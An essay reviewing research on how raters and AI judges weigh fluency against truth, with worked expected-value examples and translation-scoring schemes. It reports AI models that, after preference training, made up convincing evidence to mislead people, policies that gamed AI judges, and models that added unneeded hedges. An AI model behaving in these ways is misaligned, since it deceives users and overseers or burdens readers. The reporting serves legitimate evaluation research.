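Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether raters mind falsehoods more than bad grammar. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, and edited the answers by hand where necessary. Some answers were correct, some had minor or major factual errors, and some were correct but had spelling mistakes or faulty grammar. Each kind had a version of about 100 words and one of about 50.

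For a question about stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The ungrammatical answer gave sensible advice, but it began "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly, practicing a meditation".

Wu and Aji paired every kind of answer with every other kind, in both orders, which made 5,280 comparisons. A group of 377 American crowd workers judged them, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie. Twenty experts, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200. GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, also acted as judges.

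The researchers turned these judgments into Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. Each kind of answer starts at 1000 and gains points by beating others. If A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), A's expected score against B is

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. After each comparison, A's rating changes by 32 times the difference between its actual and expected scores, so beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. A lead of 10 points implies an expected score of 51%, and a lead of 200 points implies 76%.

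| Long answers | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Correct, with faulty grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

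Crowd workers rated answers with major factual errors about the same as correct answers with faulty grammar (Elo ratings of 1025 and 1015). Experts clearly preferred the correct answers (1108 to 892), which gives those answers an expected score of about 78% against the false ones. GPT-4 preferred the false answers (861 to 771), as did Claude-1.

The crowd workers don't seem to have cared much about factual errors or poor English. Their ratings for all 12 kinds of answer lie between 921 and 1091. By the rating formula, a correct answer would score 59% against one with major factual errors and 61% against an ungrammatical one. Training a model on their choices would therefore penalize major factual errors, such as recommending ten cups of coffee, about as lightly as poor English.

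GPT-4 penalised major errors, but it penalised faulty grammar slightly more. A correct answer would score about 97% against one with major errors. GPT-4 penalised spelling mistakes much less, and it rated correct answers with misspellings far above false ones in clean prose (1213 against 861).

The expert ratings are imprecise because each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons. The two AI judges are more than three years old, so their ratings are poor evidence about current models.

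### Separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language

Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language, and GPT-4's preference reversed on accuracy. It rated ungrammatical correct answers 1018 for accuracy and answers with major errors 794. The language ratings were 560 and 995, and the helpfulness ratings were almost equal, at 908 and 926. GPT-4's separate ratings evidently distinguished the two faults, but its single verdict had given grammar too much weight.

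Scoring accuracy and language separately helped the crowd workers much less. They scored short correct answers 963 for accuracy and short answers with major errors 955. For language, they scored long correct answers 1036 and ungrammatical ones 991. These results fit poorly with the idea that raters notice style but miss substance, because these raters barely noticed either.

Even the experts didn't completely separate language from accuracy. They scored the language of correct answers at 1109 and that of answers with major factual errors at 1010, although both were in clean English. The false content seems to have lowered their opinion of the writing.

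Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a similar confusion. They showed crowd workers answers that belonged to a different question. The workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked more of them as factually wrong, even though pairing an answer with the wrong question doesn't make it false.

### Confident answers and missed errors

In their main experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group to rate the quality of 900 texts, mostly by language models, and another group to mark ten kinds of error in them. Refusing to answer a reasonable request lowered the quality ratings most. Factual errors lowered them too, but by much less.

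Spelling and grammar mistakes had no measurable effect, because they occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts. So by 2023, raters had very little bad English to penalise. Preference training could still change how such models sounded, though it probably couldn't make them much more fluent.

To test the effect of tone, the researchers told models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, then compared crowd workers' judgments with their own careful checks of a sample. The workers missed many factual errors, and more of them when the text was assertive. The workers also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts in the models' ordinary style, but the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious texts, possibly because these were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing for, so their checks are not a perfect standard.

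Texts that sounded more assertive got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. A good answer may deserve to sound confident, so the correlation doesn't prove that tone raised the ratings. But a reward model trained on such ratings could still learn to score confident answers higher. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because it comes from only one model.

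### Training that made errors harder to spot

Wen and colleagues tested whether preference training makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. People could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

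| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers people accepted, before and after training | People's overall error rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a reward model made for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, with a reward model based on general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

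The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, but people approved of them more often. On the story task, the trained models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other.

The programs don't fit well with the idea that fluency hides errors, because training made the incorrect ones less readable. People who couldn't follow the code relied on a few simple tests of their own, which the incorrect programs often passed. People can miss errors because a text is hard to check, as well as because it is easy to read.

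The story task also has a serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the stories. The language model saw only a short opening passage, which lacked the information needed to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The language model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so training could reward little except sounding right.

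Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the other two set-ups or the tests with people, so we don't know whether the remaining errors were still unusually convincing.

This makes the original experiment weak evidence about ordinary training, but it is still a good demonstration of what can happen when the reward model has no way to distinguish true answers from false ones. In another comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on whether their answers were correct, and these models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

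### Small biases that grow

Reward models can also exaggerate the biases of the people they learn from. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, while trying to keep everything else the same. For instance, they added jargon by turning advice that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

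The reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of human judges on 39.4% of these pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. For jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time.

Part of the cause seems to be the training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the original raters had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, a slight preference that may have had nothing to do with the jargon itself. On the rewritten pairs, the added features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. If a slight preference for smooth prose grew in the same way, a reward model could favor such prose far more than the raters did. The study didn't test this because it didn't vary grammar or truth.

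Extra training can reduce the problem. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples in which the answer with the unwanted feature was the worse one, disagreement fell to 32.5%. But it rose slightly for lists and flattery because the training overcorrected.

### Confidence and polish in peer review

Developers and researchers now often use language models as judges in place of people. Some of these judges still respond strongly to confident wording, but much less to polished English.

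In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to a major AI conference. Two versions differed in how confident they sounded, and two in whether they resembled the writing of native or non-native English speakers. Six language models then reviewed each version.

All six gave the confident version the higher score more often than the cautious one, by ratios from 1.3 to 7.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest ratio, would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious version. For native-like English, the ratios ranged from 0.9 to 1.3, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

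The reviewers could detect more polished English. When told to give style substantial weight, GPT-5.5 chose the native-like version 6.8 times as often as the other one. Without that instruction, the difference had little effect on its choices.

The confidence result may partly reflect how hesitant the cautious versions were. They contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores from all three models, while removing emphatic words made less difference. Every version was grammatical, so the experiment can't show how these reviewers would treat a sound paper full of grammatical mistakes.

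### Whether current judges still prefer polish to truth

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) separates bias from error, either of which can lead a judge to choose a fluent falsehood. A biased judge favors polish even when two answers are equally good. A judge that makes an error fails to detect that the statement is false. Better knowledge should correct the error but not necessarily the bias.

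Bias towards polished-looking answers remains common. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and bullet points. In a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five AI judges chose the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time, while two people averaged 57%. This bias does little harm if both answers are true, but it matters if formatting can lead a judge to choose a false answer over a true one.

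RM-Bench, a test that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes, checks for this by pairing plain correct answers with wrong answers that are longer or better formatted. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that suppressing six reward models' response to formatting made them 3.4 to 10.3 percentage points more accurate on the hardest pairs. So formatting had led these models to choose some wrong answers over right ones.

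Model judges have become much better at noticing falsehoods. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct answers and asked seven models to pick the better version. On the most difficult factual errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 80.8% of the time and the older GPT-4o 42.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap is large, though there were only 39 such pairs.

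The newer judge was also less affected by padding and polish. On another set of difficult pairs, Li and colleagues padded the wrong answer to about twice its length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly both with and without the padding on 84.7% of pairs, compared with 20.4% for GPT-4o. When the researchers polished both answers instead, the figures were 84.7% and 36.7%. These gaps are probably larger than they would be on ordinary answers, because the set contained only pairs that at least one of the seven judges had got wrong. Across all pairs, most judges scored above 90% on most of the tests.

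Newer judges still often miss what an answer leaves out. When the flaw was a missing qualification, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both chose correctly only 36.7% of the time on the hardest pairs. An answer that omits an important exception can still read well and contain only true sentences.

None of these tests repeats Wu and Aji's comparison between fluent falsehoods and ungrammatical truths. A judge that can spot subtle errors would presumably reject the answer about ten cups of coffee a day, however badly written the alternative was. But it might still choose a fluent answer with an error it can't detect over a clumsy but correct one.

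### Judges under pressure from training

A judge that does well on ordinary answers may do worse on answers from a model trained on its rewards. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school maths problems, using rewards from AI judges that couldn't see the correct answers. The judges accepted more and more answers, but the models' accuracy stayed flat or fell. One accepted solution was clearly written and correct until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Stronger judges accepted wrong answers less often, so better judges should reduce the problem, though these models were far smaller than commercial ones.

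Giving the judge the correct answer may help more. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that judges given the correct answer accepted no wrong answers in checks of 100 responses before training and 100 after. This works for factual questions with known answers, but not for most of what people ask a chatbot. When no correct answer is available, a debate between models may help the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), accuracy stayed near its peak during training with debates but declined during ordinary training with an AI judge.

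Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so using several helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that six leading models provided about as much evidence as two independent judges would.

Models can also pick up these shared mistakes in training. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that models trained on a judge's scores more often declined to answer the kinds of question where that judge accepted the fewest answers. Of the right answers that any one judge rejected, most of the other judges also rejected 61% to 88%, so replacing one judge with another would leave many of the same blind spots.

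## How to rank veracity against other qualities of a text

Good prose makes both truths and falsehoods more believable. The argument's final step, that anyone who builds, tests or chooses a text generator should put veracity before fluency, therefore depends on how often the system is right and how much damage it does when it is wrong.

### When better prose helps

Suppose a reader acts on a statement with probability b, gains G if it is true and loses L if it is false. If the system is right with probability p, the statement's expected value to the reader is

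value = b[pG − (1 − p)L]

Better prose raises b. This helps only if the part in brackets is positive, which means that

p > L / (G + L)

For example, suppose a right answer to a health question does one unit of good and a wrong answer does nine units of harm. The threshold for doing more good than harm is then 90% accuracy. If the system is right 95% of the time, the value of a statement is 0.5b, where b is the share of readers who act on it, so a rewrite that raises b from 40% to 50% adds 0.05 units of good per statement. If the system is right 85% of the time, the value is −0.5b, and the same rewrite adds 0.05 units of harm.

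A film recommendation might need only a 50% chance of being right to be worth giving, since a bad film does about as much harm as a good one does good. Advice that does 99 times as much harm when wrong as it does good when right would need a 99% chance.

Even above the threshold, accuracy is often worth more than fluency. If the health system is right 95% of the time and half of its readers act on what they read, raising accuracy by one percentage point adds 0.05 units per statement, while raising the share of readers who act by one point adds only 0.005. Fluency can be worth more when a text is accurate but hardly anyone uses it. If the system is right 99% of the time and only 5% of readers act, an extra point of accuracy adds 0.005 units and an extra point in the share of readers who act adds 0.009.

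All of this assumes that better prose raises belief in true and false statements equally. If it raises belief in true statements by x percentage points and in false ones by y, the threshold becomes yL / (xG + yL). For the health system, that gives:

| Effect of better prose on belief | Accuracy needed for it to help |
|---|---|
| The same for true and false statements | 90% |
| Four times as large for true statements | 69% |
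| Twice as large for false statements | 95% |

The second row uses the ratio from the study of GPT-3's tweets, though fluency may not explain all of that difference. The third row is a guess at the effect if good prose also discourages checking. Checks mostly stop people from acting on falsehoods, so the main effect of fewer checks would be that more people act on them.

### Three ways to rank

Suppose a hospital is choosing between three systems to answer patients' questions. The veracity score is the percentage of true statements, and the last column uses the same gains and losses as before. All the numbers are invented.

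| System | Veracity | Fluency | Average of the two | Readers who act | Value per statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 98 | 40 | 69 | 20% | 0.16 |
| Balanced | 94 | 85 | 89.5 | 50% | 0.20 |
| Smooth | 82 | 100 | 91 | 60% | −0.48 |

If the hospital goes by the average, it will choose Smooth, the only system that does more harm than good. If it requires a veracity score of at least 90 and then picks the most fluent system, it will choose Balanced. If it gives veracity strict priority, so that fluency only breaks ties, it will choose Careful. Balanced has the highest value, but Careful would overtake it if 30% of Careful's readers acted on its answers.

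Averaging scores for accuracy and fluency can give absurd results, because enough fluency can make up for any amount of falsehood. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary translator that ignores the original and prints random, natural-sounding sentences. It might score 0 for accuracy and 100 for fluency, and its average of 50 would beat the 45 of a rough but usable translator that scored 60 and 30.

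Multiplying the scores would fix that case, because anything times zero is zero. *Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* (Jolly, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2021) uses such a product to choose between edited versions of a text, scoring each for fluency, length and how well it keeps the meaning. But a product protects only against very low scores. It would give Careful 0.39, Balanced 0.80 and Smooth 0.82, so the hospital would still choose Smooth. Giving veracity 90% of the weight in an average would put Balanced first, but the right weight depends on the stakes.

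With a simple threshold for veracity, extra accuracy doesn't improve a system's rank once it has passed. A system that scores 90 for veracity and 86 for fluency would rank above one that scores 99 and 85, although the first has an expected value of zero.

Under strict priority, an unreadable system that scores 98.1 for veracity would rank above a perfectly fluent one that scores 98.0. A gap that small probably doesn't reflect a real difference in veracity. Two systems that are each right 98% of the time will typically differ by about half a point by chance on a test of 1,000 questions.

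A sensible compromise is to set a veracity threshold according to the stakes, then rank the systems that meet it by both veracity and fluency, with more weight on veracity. Ranking by expected value would be better, but developers seldom know how many readers will act on a text or what will happen to those who do.

### How translators score errors

Professional translators have a scoring system that combines a weighted total with a pass mark. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), reviewers mark each error in a translation and record its type, such as accuracy or style, and its severity. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, give the default penalties as 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, which makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or risks serious harm. The basic score is

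score = 100 × (1 − penalty points / number of words)

Suppose the pass mark for a 1,000-word medical leaflet is 99, which allows 10 penalty points. A translation with one major mistranslation scores 99.5 and passes, while one with eleven minor slips of style scores 98.9 and fails. A translation that gave a dangerously wrong dose would contain a critical error, so it would score 97.5 and fail.

A text that gives the wrong dose would not fail at every passing score. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a client might require a score of 99.5 for legal texts but accept 97.2 for technical help that users write for each other. A text with a critical error could pass at 97.2, which is a good reason for the common rule that a single critical error fails the whole text.

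By default, MQM gives accuracy and style equal weight and relies on severity to separate harmful errors from harmless ones. Clients can change the weights, for instance by giving more to accuracy in legal texts or to style in marketing. *LQM* (2026) keeps the equal weights and the severity penalties of 1, 5 and 25 points.

The version of MQM in *Experts, Errors, and Context* also rates an error's severity separately from its type. The penalty for a badly spaced comma is 0.1 points, but the penalty for leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma" is 5 because that changes the meaning. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with telling systems apart. That is a good statistical reason, but it doesn't show that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one.

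Accuracy in MQM means agreement with the source text, so it is closer to adequacy than to veracity. Even when adequacy and fluency have equal weights, adequacy has more influence on which translation systems rank highest. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) separated the two kinds of error in five sets of MQM scores from 2023 and 2024. Adequacy and fluency scores ranked the two systems differently in 26% to 33% of pairs. The combined score matched the adequacy ranking in 96% of pairs on average and the fluency ranking in 76%.

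Reviewers may be treating adequacy errors as more severe, but Shayegh and colleagues found that the choice of systems also matters. If the systems differ a lot in adequacy and little in fluency, adequacy will largely decide the ranking. The same formula could therefore reward fluency when the systems are similar in adequacy.

Flamich and colleagues argue against using a single score for accuracy and naturalness. They prove that once a translation system is as good as possible, making it more natural can't make it more accurate and will almost always make it less accurate. For example, the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" says that the speaker's teacher is nice and is a woman. "My teacher is nice" is natural but omits her sex, while "My female teacher is nice" includes it but sounds odd. A poor system can still improve in both respects, which may be why the two scores rose and fell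 together when machine translation was worse. Flamich and colleagues recommend plotting systems on two axes so that buyers can see how much of one quality they are giving up for the other.

The proof doesn't apply directly to veracity. A translator has to convey what the original says, whereas someone answering a question can choose among many true statements and many ways to word them.

### Tests of factual accuracy

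Tests with short factual questions mostly grade each response as right, wrong or declined, without measuring fluency. Their designers have to decide how to weigh accuracy against willingness to answer.

The ranking of OpenAI's two older models depends on the scoring rule. Under the usual rule, which doesn't penalise wrong answers, o4-mini comes out slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, as in the health example, o4-mini scores −651 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −212. Kalai and colleagues recommend using penalties like this and stating them in the instructions. A model then gets its best score by answering only when it is at least 90% sure, the same threshold as before.

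But a model that declined every question would score zero and beat both. The comparison that put Gemini 4 Carbon first avoided this problem by setting a minimum for right answers and then ranking by veracity, which reverses the hospital's threshold rule.

### OpenAI's rules on honesty

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company's models should behave, states that a model should normally refuse to answer rather than lie. If someone asks whether its confidential instructions include the word "delve", the model should decline to say, even though a false "No" would read more smoothly. It may lie only as a last resort, when nothing else would protect information it has been told to keep secret.

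The rules also cover statements that are true but misleading or too certain. If someone asks for the distance to the sun in miles and the model is allowed to use only metric units, it should give the answer in kilometres and mention the restriction. If someone gets dizzy on standing up, the model should explain the likely cause and mention others. "You have orthostatic hypotension" breaks the rules because it is too certain, although it is fluent and may well be true.

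OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec did not give honesty absolute priority. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, it ranked the rules against lying and factual errors above the advice to express uncertainty, which was only a guideline, but below the rules that neither developers nor users could override.

OpenAI has since revised the document several times. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle questions with false premises and added a section on models being clear about their limits. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reports that an October revision organised the rules around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and dropped most of the detailed guidance on style.

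A rule against lying does little about hallucinations, which are unintended, but OpenAI's rules also cover factual errors. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests of how well models follow those rules.

OpenAI also treats too much caution as a fault. Its notes on a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant list more accurate answers and fewer unnecessary caveats that interrupt the conversation as improvements.

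### What strict priority would cost

A true text does no good if nobody can read it. In the formula, b is then zero, and so is the value. This matters especially for corrections, which compete with falsehoods that may be very readable. Jolly and colleagues point out that fact-checkers' full reasoning is often too long for ordinary readers, and that programs that pick out key sentences produce disjointed summaries. Human raters found edited versions of these summaries more fluent and concise, though that doesn't show that the editing changed anyone's mind.

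Some texts don't need to be true. A novel can give a detective an invented address without harming any reader, so L and the threshold are both zero. If veracity always came first, a dull story with no factual errors would rank above a good one with a few.

A vague answer can score well on veracity and still be almost useless, as with "Many people recover from colds." Heavily qualified answers can have a similar problem, and there is some evidence that asking for accuracy encourages them.

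Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had 12 language models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. They counted qualifications that had no support in the paragraph the model was given, such as a statement that the results "do not by themselves establish" some conclusion. The original paragraphs had 0.04 of these per 100 words. GPT-6-astra's revisions had 0.94 when the researchers asked it to make the paragraphs hold up under peer review, and 0.03 when they asked it only to polish them. Claude and DeepSeek models added almost none in either case.

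In a further test, GPT-6-astra added about 80% as many qualifications when asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph as when asked for one that would survive peer review. It added fewer when told to state each claim as strongly as the evidence allowed, so developers who want accuracy may do better to give that instruction than to ask for caution.

Some of the caution was justified. Two PhD students compared the full papers with rewrites produced under a stronger instruction to address reviewers' likely concerns. Both agreed that GPT-6-astra had retracted 18 claims and that 13 of the retractions were warranted. The added qualifications were less useful. Of the 60 the students checked, including some by other models, both called 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

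Four other PhD students then read 20 paragraphs, some polished by GPT-6-astra and others revised to address reviewers' concerns. On seven-point scales, they rated the revised paragraphs lower for ease of reading (5.05 against 5.75) and higher for effort (3.60 against 2.55). They answered every comprehension question correctly for both kinds, so the extra caution made reading take more effort but didn't reduce their understanding, at least on questions this easy. This is weak evidence about readers in general, because there were only four readers and the rewrites differed in other ways too.

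AI reviewers preferred the cautious versions. Removing only the unsupported qualifications lowered the overall scores they gave by 0.82 points out of 10, although the cuts also removed about a fifth of the words. This seems to conflict with Macharla Vasu and colleagues, who found that AI reviewers favour confident papers, possibly because Liao and colleagues told their reviewers to score how well the claims matched the evidence, and a narrower claim is easier to match. Developers who train a model on such scores could get text that is harder to read and only slightly more accurate.

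### Warnings that leave the prose alone

The one advantage of clumsy prose is that it may make readers more careful. Developers can try to warn readers in other ways while keeping the prose clear, but the warnings have to appear in the right places.

Suppose 90% of the questions people ask a health system are common, and it answers 98% of them correctly. The other 10% are obscure, and it answers half of them correctly. Suppose also that half of readers act on an ordinary answer and 20% act on one with a warning, with the same gains and losses as before.

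| Where the warning appears | Value from common questions | Value from obscure questions | Total per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.36 | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| On obscure questions only | 0.36 | −0.08 | 0.28 |
| On every question | 0.14 | −0.08 | 0.06 |

A well-placed warning makes the system much more useful, but putting a warning on every answer is worse than having none, because it discourages people from using many good answers.

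The simplest warning is a phrase that expresses doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Some over-reliance remained. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

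Wording that reflects a model's confidence can also help people judge when to trust its answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the explanations sounded more or less sure depending on the model's confidence.

Another approach is to mark doubtful passages. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) highlighted parts of a model's answers in colour to show how confident the model was in them. With the highlighting, people spotted substantially more of the incorrect information and made more accurate decisions.

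Links to sources can help too. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, both right and wrong, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources. However, a display of evidence is unreliable if the checking behind it is poor. Zhang and colleagues found that their automatic version did little better than guessing.

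Warnings in words have a similar weakness, because models don't use them consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. It measured a model's confidence in a statement by repeating the question and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the statement. It then calculated each model's average confidence when it used a phrase such as "I think".

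These averages predicted a model's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 on similar questions and 0.12 to 0.29 on different kinds of question. A reader who learns what "I think" means when a model answers history questions may therefore misjudge what the phrase means when the model answers medical questions.

Whether a sentence contains a hedge seems to be more informative than which hedge it contains. Most models ranked phrases by confidence in a fairly similar order across sets of questions, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left those sentences out. Readers may do better with a plain distinction between "sure" and "not sure" than with finer degrees of doubt.

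Even perfectly consistent hedging would reflect a model's confidence rather than whether its claims are true. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which would count as a sign of doubt, but a model that gave the same wrong date every time would be treated as certain.
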